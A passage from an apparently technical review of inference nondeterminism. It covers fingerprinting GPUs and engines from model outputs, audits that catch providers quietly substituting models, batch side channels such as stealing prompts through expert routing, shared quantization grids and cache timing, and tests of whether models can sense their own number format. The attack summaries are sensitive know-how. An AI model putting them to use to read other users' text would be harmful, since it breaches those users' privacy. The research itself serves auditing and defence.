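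The 2021 study searched for such boundary images by making small changes to ordinary ones. In batches of 100, the label differed between machines for 48 percent of the images with the smallest network, and for 12 and 3 percent with the two larger ones. *iNNformant* (2021), a follow-up by the same team, used sets of boundary images to tell four types of processor apart by the labels each produced.

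These images correspond to the near-ties between tokens that make greedy answers diverge. An observer who sees only text needs questions that produce such near-ties, because the setup doesn't visibly change the answers to other questions.

### Identifying GPUs from probabilities

Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to GPUs and large language models in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*. They found boundary inputs hard to construct for language models, so they relied on log probabilities instead. These are the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to candidate tokens, and some services return them along with the text. They trained a classifier on examples produced on each candidate setup, then used it to assign new responses to one of those setups.

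| What the classifier had to tell apart | Classes | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPU types, same format and kernel | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| Three GPU types, two number formats, three attention kernels | 18 | 83.9% | 5.6% |
| Two GPU types, two formats, two kernels, two ways of dividing the work, all in SGLang | 16 | 99.1% | 6.3% |
| Four multi-GPU systems, two formats, 70-billion-parameter model | 8 | 97.3% | 12.5% |
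| Four number formats, on models absent from the training data | 4 | 22.7–60.3% | 25% |

The results are strong in the first four rows, where the observer has the model's weights. The 83.9 percent averages two very different groups. The classifier identified all nine bf16 setups every time, but the nine fp16 setups only 64 to 74 percent of the time. Bf16 rounds more coarsely, which probably makes the differences between setups easier to see. Fp16 setups aren't always hard to identify, though, since every one in the SGLang test scored at least 95 percent.

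The fourth row combines the effects of GPU type and GPU count, because the systems differed in both. However, one system had eight L40s and another had eight A40s, with the work divided in the same way, and the classifier still separated them with at least 92 percent accuracy in either format. That result is better evidence of a difference between chips than the overall average is.

The last row describes an observer who does not have the served model's weights and must learn from other models. Zhang and colleagues report that their results here are up to three times better than chance, but that figure also covers image classifiers. For language models, the best result was 60.3 percent, or 2.4 times chance, and the worst was slightly below chance. The classifier had to recognise four number formats, two of which were forms of quantization that change the weights themselves. Zhang and colleagues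 did not try to identify the GPU behind an unfamiliar language model.

With an image classifier, their methods could not distinguish two NVIDIA cards of the same generation, the RTX 8000 and the RTX 2080 Ti, or several CUDA versions on one card. These setups appear to be in the same equivalence class. Batch size, by contrast, changed the logits so much that the observer needed separate examples for each common size.

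The method also needs more detail than most services give. In several of the language-model experiments, the classifier read the log probabilities of the 256 most likely tokens at each step. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a model marketplace where each endpoint is one provider's offering of one model. Only 23 percent returned any log probabilities, and none returned more than 20 per token.

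### Identifying setups from text alone

In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) used a method that does not need log probabilities. The observer knows the model and its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) but sees only the text of its answers. The researchers built 30 setups from four inference engines, six pieces of attention software and three NVIDIA GPUs (the H100, the A100 and the much smaller L4). They ran three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on each setup in bf16. They asked questions that exercised different stages of the computation, and separate classifiers predicted the engine, the attention software and the GPU from the answers.

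| Component | Chance | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 0.6 | Temp. 0.9 | Wrong temp. assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 25% | 100% | 80% | 76% | 76% | 38–49% |
| Attention software | 17% | 100% | 71% | 58% | 46% | 30–38% |
| GPU | 33% | 100% | 78% | 59% | 58% | 34–42% |

The figures are averages over the three models. In the last column, the observer had collected examples at one non-zero temperature while the service ran at another.

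The perfect scores at temperature zero are partly explained by the fixed batch conditions. Each setup gives the same answers every time, so the classifier only has to look up a set of answers it has already seen. A score of 100 percent means that no two setups with different components gave the same answers to all the questions. The scores still show that differences between setups change the text often enough to tell them apart. About 10 questions were enough to identify the engine reliably, and for one model, only 113 were needed to identify all three components.

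At higher temperatures, the answers vary anyway, so the observer has to estimate probabilities from repeated answers. Wimbauer and colleagues give an example of how much there is to find. On one yes-or-no question, a Qwen model gave "yes" a probability of 50.0 percent with SGLang and 56.2 percent with TensorRT-LLM, on the same type of GPU and with the same attention software. If an observer asks the question 50 times on each, the share of "yes" answers has a standard error of

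√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 7 percentage points,

which is larger than the gap. One question therefore reveals very little, but a hundred of them together can reveal a lot. Wimbauer and colleagues repeated each question 50 times in these tests, which comes to more than 5,000 requests per identification, although accuracy stopped improving after 10 to 20 repetitions.

The results also varied widely between models. At temperature 0.9, the GPU classifier was right 70 percent of the time for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model but only 47 percent for the Llama model.

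The chance levels for software make the method look somewhat better than it is. They assume that every option is equally common, but not all attention software works with every engine. FlashInfer works with three of the four engines and appears in 9 of the 30 setups, so an observer who always guessed it would be right 30 percent of the time, well above the stated 17 percent. Compared with 30 percent, the 46 percent accuracy at temperature 0.9 is a modest improvement, and the 30 to 38 percent with the wrong temperature is little or no improvement. For GPUs, 33 percent is the right baseline because each of the three appears in ten setups. With the wrong temperature, the GPU results were barely above that.

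The engine is the easiest component to identify, but rounding may not be the reason. The hidden defaults that Pape and colleagues found would also distinguish engines, even at high temperature, because they shift many probabilities at once. Wimbauer and colleagues attribute their results to numerical differences, but confirming this for the engine would require matching all such settings first. The GPU results are better evidence about rounding, since the same engine and attention software can run on all three cards.

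### How the method fares outside the laboratory

Wimbauer and colleagues tested several ways a real service might differ from the observer's copies. Replacing the standard system prompt with one written for a particular application had almost no effect on accuracy, which was about 99.7 percent at temperature zero, as long as the observer knew the new prompt.

Batch size mattered more. They trained the classifiers on batches of 32, 64 and 128 and tested them on batches of 256, again at temperature zero. For the larger Qwen model, accuracy was still at least 94 percent for each component. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, GPU accuracy fell from 100 to 68 percent, which is more than the marginal drop they describe. The batches were also fixed. Neither Wimbauer and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues identified setups on a busy server, where other users' traffic keeps changing the batch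 and the numbers might also reveal something about those users.

The most serious limitation is the need for reference copies, because a classifier cannot identify a GPU or an engine that was missing from its training data. When Wimbauer and colleagues left out every setup with a given component, such as the A100, the classifiers could still often identify the engine in the omitted setups, but the other components were harder to identify. An observer can rent most GPUs and download the popular engines, so it is practical to copy the setups of a typical service for open models. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run private software and models, and Wimbauer and colleagues call preparing such copies "infeasible" for these systems. They add that identification may be impossible there without prior knowledge of the setup.

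It is also unclear how the method would perform on much larger models. Wimbauer and colleagues expect it to work better because numerical differences grow with the amount of computation. Fu and colleagues found no such growth with model size, but they varied the other requests in the batch rather than the setup, so this expectation still needs to be tested.

There is good evidence that text can reveal the setup behind an open model run at temperature zero, with known instructions and steady traffic. The evidence is much weaker for an ordinary chat service, which samples at random and may send successive requests to different machines. Every response in these experiments came from a single known setup. If a service uses several setups, an observer who pools its answers would have a mixture that may not match any of the reference copies.

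### What a provider could do about it

Providers may want to hide their setups for security reasons. Wimbauer and colleagues point out that popular engines have had critical vulnerabilities, and that an attacker who knows the engine knows which ones to try. Customers may want the setup to be identifiable, since they could use the same method to check that they are getting the GPU they pay for. Regulators might use it to check compliance.

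The most thorough defence would be for all providers to use hardware and software that compute identically, so that every setup falls into one equivalence class. Wimbauer and colleagues consider this unrealistic for large services because they choose different chips and software to suit different budgets, speeds and model sizes.

A provider could instead add random noise to the model or its input to hide the differences between setups. The noise must be strong enough to change some answers that would otherwise be stable. Wimbauer and colleagues think most everyday applications could tolerate this, but medical decision support and safety-critical control might not. The noise would also end reproducibility at temperature zero, which some customers rely on. Zhang and colleagues suggest randomly flipping bits in the logits, which takes very little computation, or adding noise to the input, which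 may make the answers worse. Neither team reports testing these defences, so it is uncertain how much noise would stop an observer who averages over many answers.

Limiting the number and length of requests is the easiest defence to introduce, and it barely affects ordinary users. It works because identification takes hundreds of prompts, or thousands of requests when the service samples at random. An observer can get around the limits by spreading the requests over several accounts.

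### Detecting a change without identifying it

Related studies aim to help customers check whether a provider is serving the model it advertises or has quietly replaced it with a cheaper one. In these audits, rounding differences mostly cause false alarms.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a sample of answers from a service with a sample from the original model. If x and x′ are two answers to the same prompt from the service, y and y′ are two from the original, and k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, the test estimates

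E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

This is zero when both samples come from the same distribution, and positive when answers tend to agree more within each source than between the two. With an average of ten samples for each of 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent for changes such as quantization and watermarking, at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. It was much weaker at telling an fp16 copy of a model from a full-precision one. Ordinary rounding thus shifts the distribution of a model's text very little, and Wimbauer and colleagues got stronger results because they chose questions that reveal its effects.

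Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 of them gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. They accepted a match with either the full-precision or the fp16 version, so a switch to fp16 would not explain the failures. Some endpoints' answers were as far from the original model's as a different model's would be. The test cannot show the reason, which might be quantization, a mistake in the sampling settings or something else.

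Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of audit in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* and were more pessimistic. Classifiers trained to tell a quantized model's text from the original's scored between 48 and 52 percent, no better than guessing. The test from Gao and colleagues detected quantization in smaller models less than 20 percent of the time. It could detect quantization in a larger model, but not when the provider sent only a fifth of requests to the quantized version. Differences between inference software could also make an honest provider fail the test. Comparing greedy answers directly did not work either. For 100 questions to each of two open models, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copy.

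Log probabilities gave Cai and colleagues a much stronger signal, but an auditor needs the model's weights to use them this way, and a provider can stop returning the log probabilities. A provider can also recognise a well-known test question and send it to the genuine model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test from Gao and colleagues to unofficial resellers of commercial models, warns that a pass does not prove a service is faithful, because the test covers only the answers sampled. Audits of this kind have continued to grow. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) covers 16 models from ten families and also estimates what share of requests a reseller diverts to another model.

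An auditor who has no copy of the model can compare a service's current outputs with its earlier ones. Chauvin and colleagues did this by sending a single letter as the prompt and recording the log probabilities of the first token of the reply. Rounding makes these numbers fluctuate from one request to the next, so they compared averages over many requests. In experiments on open models, the method could detect a single step of further training. They monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. No provider confirmed any of these changes. Two of those they contacted declined to give details, and two did not reply.

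The newer method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) needs only the output text and uses prompts for which the top two candidates for the first token are nearly tied. At temperature T, a small change δ in the logit difference between the two candidates changes the first token's probability p by about p(1 − p)δ/T. At an exact tie, p is one half and the change is about δ/(4T), so sensitivity to δ grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. If one token is clearly ahead, p(1 − p) shrinks faster than T does, and the change approaches zero. At low temperature, a prompt that produces an exact tie is therefore extremely sensitive to small logit changes, and almost any other prompt is useless for detecting them.

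Such ties would almost never occur in exact arithmetic, but the team found suitable prompts for 78 percent of 131 commercial endpoints. It attributes this to the limited precision of the number formats and to variation from batching. This imprecision makes the audit possible, though it causes false alarms in other audits. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, the team found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

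Neither method of tracking changes needs a reference copy, so both can be used on private models. But they react to a new GPU or CUDA version as well as to new weights, so an outsider monitoring a large company's service could detect a change from one day to the next but would have to ask the company what had changed.

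## What can the numbers reveal about other requests in the batch?

In an ordinary model, the numbers for one request can depend on how many other requests share its batch, but not on the text of those requests, so an observer would learn only how busy the server is. The phrase "batch composition" covers both the number of requests and their text. Researchers have also found leaks that expose other users' text, but only in systems with particular design features.

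### How many neighbours, and what they say

Cankaya tested both by keeping the first request in a batch the same, changing the other requests, and comparing the first request's log probabilities and, in some runs, its internal values. The prompts were typically about 10,000 tokens long. During decode he supplied the tokens himself so that every run processed the same text.

Adding neighbours usually changed the first request's numbers, except for prompts above roughly 4,000 tokens in prefill and between some adjacent batch sizes. In prefill, longer texts removed the differences, first among the larger batches, but in decode they left fewer groups of batch sizes with identical numbers. Changing the words in the neighbouring requests had no effect on the first request's numbers in any experiment.

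Matrix arithmetic leads one to expect this. Suppose the tokens in a batch form the M rows of a matrix X, which the model multiplies by a weight matrix W. The result for row i is

Yᵢⱼ = Σₖ Xᵢₖ Wₖⱼ,

which contains no row of X except row i. The neighbours' values never enter the sum. The neighbours matter only through M, because the software picks a kernel, and so an order of addition, according to the dimensions of the matrices and not their contents. The other operations also keep requests apart, since attention reads only a request's own cache and normalization handles one token at a time.

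In prefill, M (the number of rows) is the batch size times the prompt length, while in decode it is the batch size. Four prompts of 100 tokens give 400 rows in prefill and 4 in decode. A single prompt of 4,000 tokens gives 4,000 rows in prefill, and adding more no longer changes the kernel. In decode, M is small and kernels work best when it is a multiple of certain numbers, so nearby batch sizes can have the same order of addition. As the cache grows, the attention sums get longer and the software may divide them differently, which gives these batch sizes different orders.

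Ordinary models thus have a weaker property than batch invariance. In the earlier notation, K(c)ᵢ = K(c′)ᵢ holds whenever the batches c and c′ have the same shape and contain the request x at the same position i. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) checked this in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, using small text classifiers they had trained themselves. They swapped the other texts in a batch while keeping its shape fixed, and all 1,080 comparisons on a GPU matched bit for bit. Moving a text to a different position shifted its logits by about 0.00001 but never changed its label.

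### What the batch size gives away

A batch's shape includes more than the number of requests. If an engine mixes one user's prefill with other users' decode steps, the other requests' lengths also affect the dimensions, and Cankaya notes that anyone who wants to reproduce the numbers must record those lengths.

Length can also matter for a reason unrelated to rounding. Some systems pad every text in a batch to the length of the longest. When Kasa and colleagues changed the padded length for classifiers based on GPT-2, an older model, 20 percent of the labels changed because the padding gave every word a new position number. With Qwen3, which uses only the distances between words, no labels changed in 29,463 comparisons.

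As with generated text, the effect of batch size depends heavily on the number format. In fp32, batch size changed none of 226,104 labels and moved probabilities by less than 0.001 percentage points. In bf16, the largest change in a prediction's probability was 56.7 percentage points. The effect can also grow with text length. For one set of film reviews in bf16, the largest logit difference between batches of 1 and 32 rose from 0.41 to 1.53 as the texts went from 32 to 256 tokens. These texts were all far shorter than the length at which Cankaya's prefill differences vanished.

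Inferring the batch size from the numbers is harder. Cankaya ranks batch size among the smaller influences, behind number format, attention software and chip, so an observer who doesn't know those three can't attribute a difference in the numbers to the batch. Khatri also found no common direction in the noise from different batch sizes, so the noise doesn't give a simple scale for batch size.

The generated text reveals even less about the batch. In the example from *Inference for Reasoning Models*, only a batch of 8 changed the answer, but a later repeat of the experiment gave the same answer at every batch size tested, so the changed answer was not a reliable sign of a batch of 8.

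Kadadekar tested whether the other requests in a batch affected refusals, using a server that added and removed requests continuously. Across 14,250 records and five mixtures of requests, he found no overall effect, in a test that could have detected a shift of 4.7 percentage points. Of the 31 answers that changed, 28 became less safe, but he could confirm that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1 percent of cases, and a different mixture can also change the batch's shape. In a separate test of 55 answers that had previously seemed sensitive to batching, 22 changed with standard kernels and none with batch-invariant ones, which suggests that the batch's shape caused those changes.

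### When requests compete for experts

The best-known exception occurs in some mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains several smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Some designs limit how many tokens an expert can accept from one batch. With n experts, k experts per token and T tokens in the batch, the limit is

capacity = round(C · k · T / n),

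where C is a slack factor. At C = 1, there is just enough room if the tokens spread evenly over the experts. If too many tokens go to one expert, the layer drops the excess or sends it elsewhere. One user's tokens can therefore take places that another user's tokens would have had, and the displaced tokens go through different weights or skip the experts altogether. This would happen even in exact arithmetic, so it is a routing effect and has nothing to do with rounding.

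In *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024) showed, in what they call a toy setting, that other requests in a batch can change a model's answer. They used Mixtral-8x7B, an open model with eight experts per layer. The standard version doesn't limit how many tokens each expert can process and was not affected, so they added a limit. When the limit was tight, specially chosen requests in the same batch changed the model's answer to a simple sum. These requests no longer changed the answer once each expert had room for half the tokens in the batch.

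Later that year, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, showed that the same competition could reveal the text of another request in the batch. They took two layers of Mixtral and changed the routing so that experts selected tokens from the whole batch. From this model they recovered 996 of 1,000 secret messages, each a single common English word. Their attacker had a copy of the model, decided where each request sat in the batch, and could keep the victim's request in place through repeated queries. An ordinary customer of a commercial service doesn't have this control over the batch.

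Widely used open models don't appear to have this weakness by default. *XShare* (2026) describes the standard method as sending each token to the experts with the highest scores for that token, regardless of what else is in the batch. Cankaya read Qwen3's router code and found that it works this way. Outsiders can't check private models the same way.

A smaller effect could remain even with standard routing. The matrix that an expert processes has one row for each token it receives, so the neighbours' words help determine the number of rows, which can affect the order of addition. Cankaya found that the neighbours' words never mattered, but that result doesn't separate mixture-of-experts models from others, so it doesn't settle whether this effect occurs.

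Some recent proposals would again make a token's routing depend on the other tokens in the batch, this time for speed. According to *XShare*, the tokens in a batch of 32 together activate 62 percent of a layer's experts, and those in a batch of 64 activate 95 percent. Loading these experts from memory takes much of the decode time. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (Oncescu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lets tokens use experts that the chip has already loaded for other tokens. With a batch of 16, this cut the decode time of the expert layers by 39 percent in one Qwen3 model and 15 percent in a larger one, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy. *BASE* (2026) instead limits the number of experts loaded for the whole batch. The 2024 attacks relied on different routing rules and don't automatically apply to these methods, but a service that adopted one of them could no longer assume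 that its users' requests were independent.

### When requests share a rounding grid

One rounding effect does depend on the neighbours' words. To save time and memory, some systems convert a model's activations to 8-bit integers as it runs. They divide the range of values into 255 equal steps, and the step size is

α = (largest value − smallest value) / 255.

If the software sets its rounding grid using the largest and smallest values in the whole batch, every request shares that grid. Suppose one user's activations lie between −1 and 1. The step is about 0.0078, and a value of 0.5 becomes 0.502. If another request in the batch contains a value of 10, the step grows to about 0.043 and the same 0.5 becomes 0.518.

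Kasa and colleagues measured the effect on an ordinary processor, again changing only the other texts in the batch. For classifiers that compare how likely the text is under each possible label, 2.1 percent of labels changed in batches of 8 and 3.6 percent in batches of 256. When the step size was fixed in advance, the outputs were identical to the last bit.

One request's log probabilities can reveal the text of another request in the same batch. In *Quantamination*, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered that text with 99.6 to 100 percent accuracy on three language models of 1 million to 135 million parameters. But each batch held only two requests, and the accuracy figures exclude attempts that ran for more than four hours. When the text was unlike the smallest model's training data, only 12 of 100 attempts on that model finished in one test and 8 of 100 in another. Foerster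 and colleagues also sent the same prompt to a commercial endpoint 20 times and found that the log probabilities varied, which would make such small signals harder to find.

Calculating a separate step size for each token removes the leak. The main engines for serving language models already do this by default for 8-bit integers. But Foerster and colleagues found that one popular engine's 8-bit floating-point mode and some general-purpose libraries still used batch-wide steps by default.

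An earlier survey gives some idea of how common the problem is among downloadable models. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) built a program that traces whether one user's data can reach another user's output, and ran it on 1,680 model files from the sharing site Hugging Face. It proved 361 free of such leaks, at one set of input sizes, and found leaks in 269, all caused by batch-wide step sizes. The analysis was inconclusive for the other 1,050. Küchler and colleagues note that these accidental leaks may be difficult to exploit. The backdoors in the paper's title are different because they require someone to tamper with the model first.

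### Timing, caches and network traffic

Other leaks in shared services are better documented and reveal more than rounding does. In an ordinary model, rounding could reveal server load at most, and timing responses is a simpler way to estimate that. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) treats response time as dependent on the other requests in progress, and uses the time for one group of requests to predict the time for the next. Timing doesn't give the exact batch size, but it requires no log probabilities and no copy of the serving setup.

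Shared caches can expose other users' text. Many engines keep the KV cache entries for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains that the engine looks up these entries by their tokens, regardless of who sent them. A faster reply can therefore show that someone else recently sent the same words. *Mirage* (2026) lists three earlier studies that recovered users' prompts or other inputs from these timing differences.

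*Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) examines how the timing channel loses reliability when many users compete for the same hardware. Providers can close the channel by giving each user a separate cache, but they then lose the time that sharing saves. *Mirage* proposes keeping the shared cache and disguising the timing only when someone appears to be probing it.

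Someone who can watch the network can learn about other users' requests without an account with the service. Chatbots usually send their answers a few tokens at a time, and encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the packets. *Whisper Leak* (2025) uses these patterns to infer the topic of a user's prompt, even when the provider sends tokens in groups. *NetEcho* (2025) tries to recover whole conversations in seven common types of deployment, including some with defences.

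These studies measure success differently, so one can't rank the channels on a single scale. But cache timing and network traffic can reveal what other people wrote even when the system runs an ordinary model, whereas rounding can do so only with an unusual choice of quantization.

### Can a model read its own batch size?

No published study appears to have tested this. In the nearest work, *Do You Feel Dizzy?* (2026), Dai and Fan modified two small models so that they could report their number format, but did not ask them about batch size.

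A model would have less evidence about the batch than an outside observer. Response times and packet sizes play no part in its computation, so it could only infer something about the batch from rounding. Cankaya's results suggest that for a long enough prompt, batch size doesn't affect the rounding in prefill. In decode it usually does, but the effect can change at every token as other users' requests join and leave the batch. The number format has a larger effect and normally stays the same for a whole conversation, so it would be much easier for a model to detect.

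## Can a model sense the arithmetic it is running on?

In the tests published so far, unmodified language models could not reliably name the number format they were running in, even when a researcher could identify it from their activations. Training can teach a model to name the formats in its training examples, but its answers become unreliable when the quantization method or the software changes.

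These findings address three separate questions. The first is whether the activations contain information about the serving setup, which a researcher can check by training a linear probe. The second is whether the model can give a correct self-report, meaning its own answer to a question about its state. The third is whether a model that fails at this can learn to do it. Showing that the information is present is easiest, but it proves the least about what the model can do.

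Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, measured how far the information in a model's activations can diverge from what the model reports. They altered the activations for one of nine sentences in a prompt and asked a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model which sentence it was. Early in the model's training, a linear probe found the right sentence 98.3 percent of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1 percent of the time, which is chance level. In the released base model, the probe scored 99.1 percent and the model 89.6 percent. The probe scored 37.2 percent even on an untrained network with random weights. However, the probe has an advantage over the model because the researcher trains it on labelled examples from every condition.

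### Asking the model

In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) asked four models about their own quantization. Anosognosia is a neurological condition in which patients do not recognise their own impairment. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had 8 to 32 billion parameters. The team tested each model in its original 16-bit form and in 8-bit and 4-bit versions made by several quantization methods. They asked each version whether it had an anomaly, whether it was quantized and how many bits its weights had, using 240 question patterns with shuffled answer options and no other context.

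The answers hardly differed between the 16-bit and 8-bit versions. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B said more often that it was quantized, but Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B answered much as before. The 4-bit results also varied widely across quantization methods, with error margins of almost 20 percent. Izawa and colleagues think the shifts probably reflect general damage to the model rather than recognition of that damage. Showing the models text they had written did not help.

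Dai and Fan set a harder task with nine formats: fp32, fp16, bf16 and six integer formats from 8 bits down to 2. An unmodified Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters had to pick one of the nine and was right in 11.5 percent of 1,224 trials, compared with 11.1 percent expected from random guessing. It picked fp32 or fp16 regardless of the true format. When it could answer freely, it denied having a precision. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters also scored at chance.

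Failures like these depend partly on how the question is asked. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) inserted concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's activations during an earlier part of a conversation, then asked the model whether they had done so. When they asked plainly, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3 percent after an insertion and 0.2 percent without one. When the prompt also explained how a model might have access to its earlier states, the probabilities were 39.9 and 0.8 percent. Even when the model answered "no", later layers showed signs of the insertion, but these faded in the last few layers before the output. Neither Izawa and colleagues nor Dai and Fan report giving their models such an explanation, and Izawa and colleagues also switched off step-by-step reasoning. Both studies are good evidence that models don't readily report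 their number format, but weaker evidence that no prompt could get them to report it.

### What the activations contain

Izawa and colleagues next gave identical prompts to the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of each model and trained a linear probe to identify the version from the activations at the last token. At the embedding layer, which quantization had not changed, the probe scored 33 percent, which is chance. One layer later it scored nearly 100 percent. Accuracy stayed there through the middle of the network and was still above 80 percent in the final third. The versions differed mainly in the direction of their activation vectors. A probe given only the directions did as well as one given the full vectors, while a probe given only the lengths peaked at about 60 percent.

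Almost none of this reaches the text. The team tested this by having the 16-bit model read answers written by all three versions and training a probe on its activations. The probe scored just under 40 percent. For Gemma, it correctly identified 47.6 percent of the 4-bit answers but only 36.7 percent of the 16-bit answers and 29.8 percent of the 8-bit ones. This agrees with the findings of Cai and colleagues. Wimbauer and colleagues had more success with text because they combined many answers to specially chosen questions, whereas the probe here classified one ordinary answer at a time.

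The near-perfect probe results are not evidence that activations reveal the *arithmetic*, because quantization changes the weights before the model runs. The three versions are in effect three slightly different models. The probe also had only one 8-bit and one 4-bit version of each model to learn from, so it could succeed by recognising those particular weights.

Dai and Fan's three floating-point formats come much closer to isolating the arithmetic. The developers released both models in bf16, so the fp32 and bf16 versions have identical weights, and the fp16 version differs only in a few very small weights. A linear probe did poorly at telling these formats apart. On the unmodified Qwen model, it identified the format correctly 60 percent of the time at the first layer, compared with 33 percent by chance, and was no better than chance by the middle of the network. The same kind of probe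 identified the coarser integer formats almost perfectly at every layer.

The size of the differences probably explains this. The fp16 and bf16 activations differed from the fp32 ones by less than 1 percent, while the integer formats differed by 2 percent to more than 100 percent. The floating-point activations may still contain the information, since anyone with the fp32 and bf16 activations for the same prompt could compare them directly. But a probe needs a pattern that also holds for prompts it wasn't trained on, and the effect of rounding changes with every input.

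### Training a model to tell

A model can quickly learn to report a strong trace. Izawa and colleagues trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, shared by the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a model. All three versions got the same questions, so the wording could not reveal the answer. Accuracy passed 90 percent within about 600 training steps and later reached 100 percent, including on questions held out of training.

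The adapter failed on quantization methods it hadn't been trained on. Models reduced to 8 bits by an unfamiliar method all answered "16-bit". Even with the same method, accuracy fell sharply when only the group size (the number of weights that share a scaling factor) changed. Adding a second method to the training didn't solve the problem. Training also made the models more likely to call themselves quantized or abnormal when they were running normally at 16 bits. They had learned to label a few specific traces correctly, without learning in general what quantization does to a model.

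Training on text worked even less well. Izawa and colleagues trained the 16-bit models to judge which version had written a given answer, but accuracy on single answers rose only from 33 to about 38 percent. When a model could compare answers from all three versions side by side, which a deployed model normally can't do, it identified the 4-bit one more than 85 percent of the time but still confused the other two.

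Dai and Fan tried ordinary training first, and then combined training with parts they had designed for the purpose and added to the model. The table gives the share of correct answers over the nine formats. The original backend is the one they calibrated the models for, an Apple computer's ARM processor running the inference engine llama.cpp. (A backend is the part of an engine that carries out the arithmetic on a given kind of chip.)

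| Model | Backend | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, unmodified | Original | 11.5% |
| Qwen, ordinary training | Original | 61% |
| Qwen, purpose-built addition | Original | 99.9% |
| Llama, purpose-built addition | Original | 98.9% |
| Both, purpose-built addition | Three others | 44–78% |

The 61 percent is less impressive than it looks. After ordinary training, the model named the coarse integer formats correctly but gave nearly the same answers for fp32, fp16, bf16 and the 8-bit format, which are the ones with the faintest traces. Dai and Fan point out that this was a single run of a single training method, so another method might do better. (It also comes from a smaller set of questions than the other figures.)

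With the purpose-built addition, Qwen distinguished the three floating-point formats in 967 of 968 trials, which covered six languages and several kinds of conversation. The models' scores on a mathematics benchmark did not change significantly. The answers depended on the internal signal from the added parts. When Dai and Fan blocked it, Qwen's score fell from 216 correct answers out of 216 to 71. When they replaced it with the signal for a different format, Qwen usually named that format.

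This is strong evidence that a model can report its arithmetic accurately. But the added parts supply the signal as well as the means of reporting it, so the result doesn't show that the model's own activations would have been enough. Dai and Fan write that their work shows such self-awareness can be built, "not that it emerges".

The skill is also fragile. On an Intel-type processor, NVIDIA's CUDA and Apple's Metal, the same models were right in only 44 to 78 percent of trials, because each backend rounds differently and so changes the internal signal. Training one Qwen model for two backends together raised its accuracy to 100 and 97 percent on them. But no training could teach a model to tell fp32 from fp16 on Metal, which performs identical arithmetic for both. Many of the model files that people download also mix several formats, and the answers for such files changed from one training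 run to another.

### Noise added on purpose

Models do much better when a disturbance affects only part of what they read. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They disturbed the activations for one sentence with either dropout or Gaussian noise. Dropout sets a random share of the activations to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. Gaussian noise adds a small random amount to every activation.

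In the simplest test, a model read two sentences and had to say which one the researchers had disturbed. All eight models were right about 80 percent of the time or more once the disturbance was strong enough, and most reached 100 percent. To check whether models simply chose the disturbed sentence whatever the question, Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed one of two sentences and asked questions such as which one was about animals. Every model still answered these correctly at least 95 percent of the time within a certain range of strengths, and the team kept to that range in the later tests.

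Given only one sentence, most models could still say whether the researchers had disturbed it. Without a disturbance, no model said "yes" more than 12.6 percent of the time. At the strongest disturbance, most said "yes" at least 66 percent of the time for dropout and 95.9 percent for noise. The Llama, OLMo and Gemma models did worse.

Naming the type of disturbance was much harder. Only two models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B, became more accurate on both types as the strength increased. Qwen3-32B nearly always answered "dropout", so it named noise correctly only 14.5 percent of the time even at the highest strength. When the options were the synonyms "masking" and "jitter", it identified noise 86.7 percent of the time. Fornasiere and colleagues also tried 50 unrelated pairs of labels, such as "X" and "Y", and none produced the same pattern. They note that a probe could easily tell the two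 disturbances apart, and that the puzzle is how a model connects the difference to the right words.

Evidence that a model notices Gaussian noise doesn't show that it could also notice rounding, even though rounding is often described as a kind of noise, because the strengths aren't comparable. The Gaussian noise is measured in the units of each model's own activations, whose scale varies from model to model. The noise levels that had no effect went up to 0.001 in the Mistral model and 0.14 in the Seed model, and converting either figure into a rounding error requires knowing how large the activations are.

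Dropout is easier to convert. If the dropout rate is p, each number x becomes 0 with probability p and x/(1 − p) otherwise. The average squared change is x²p/(1 − p), so dropout changes a vector by roughly

√(p / (1 − p))

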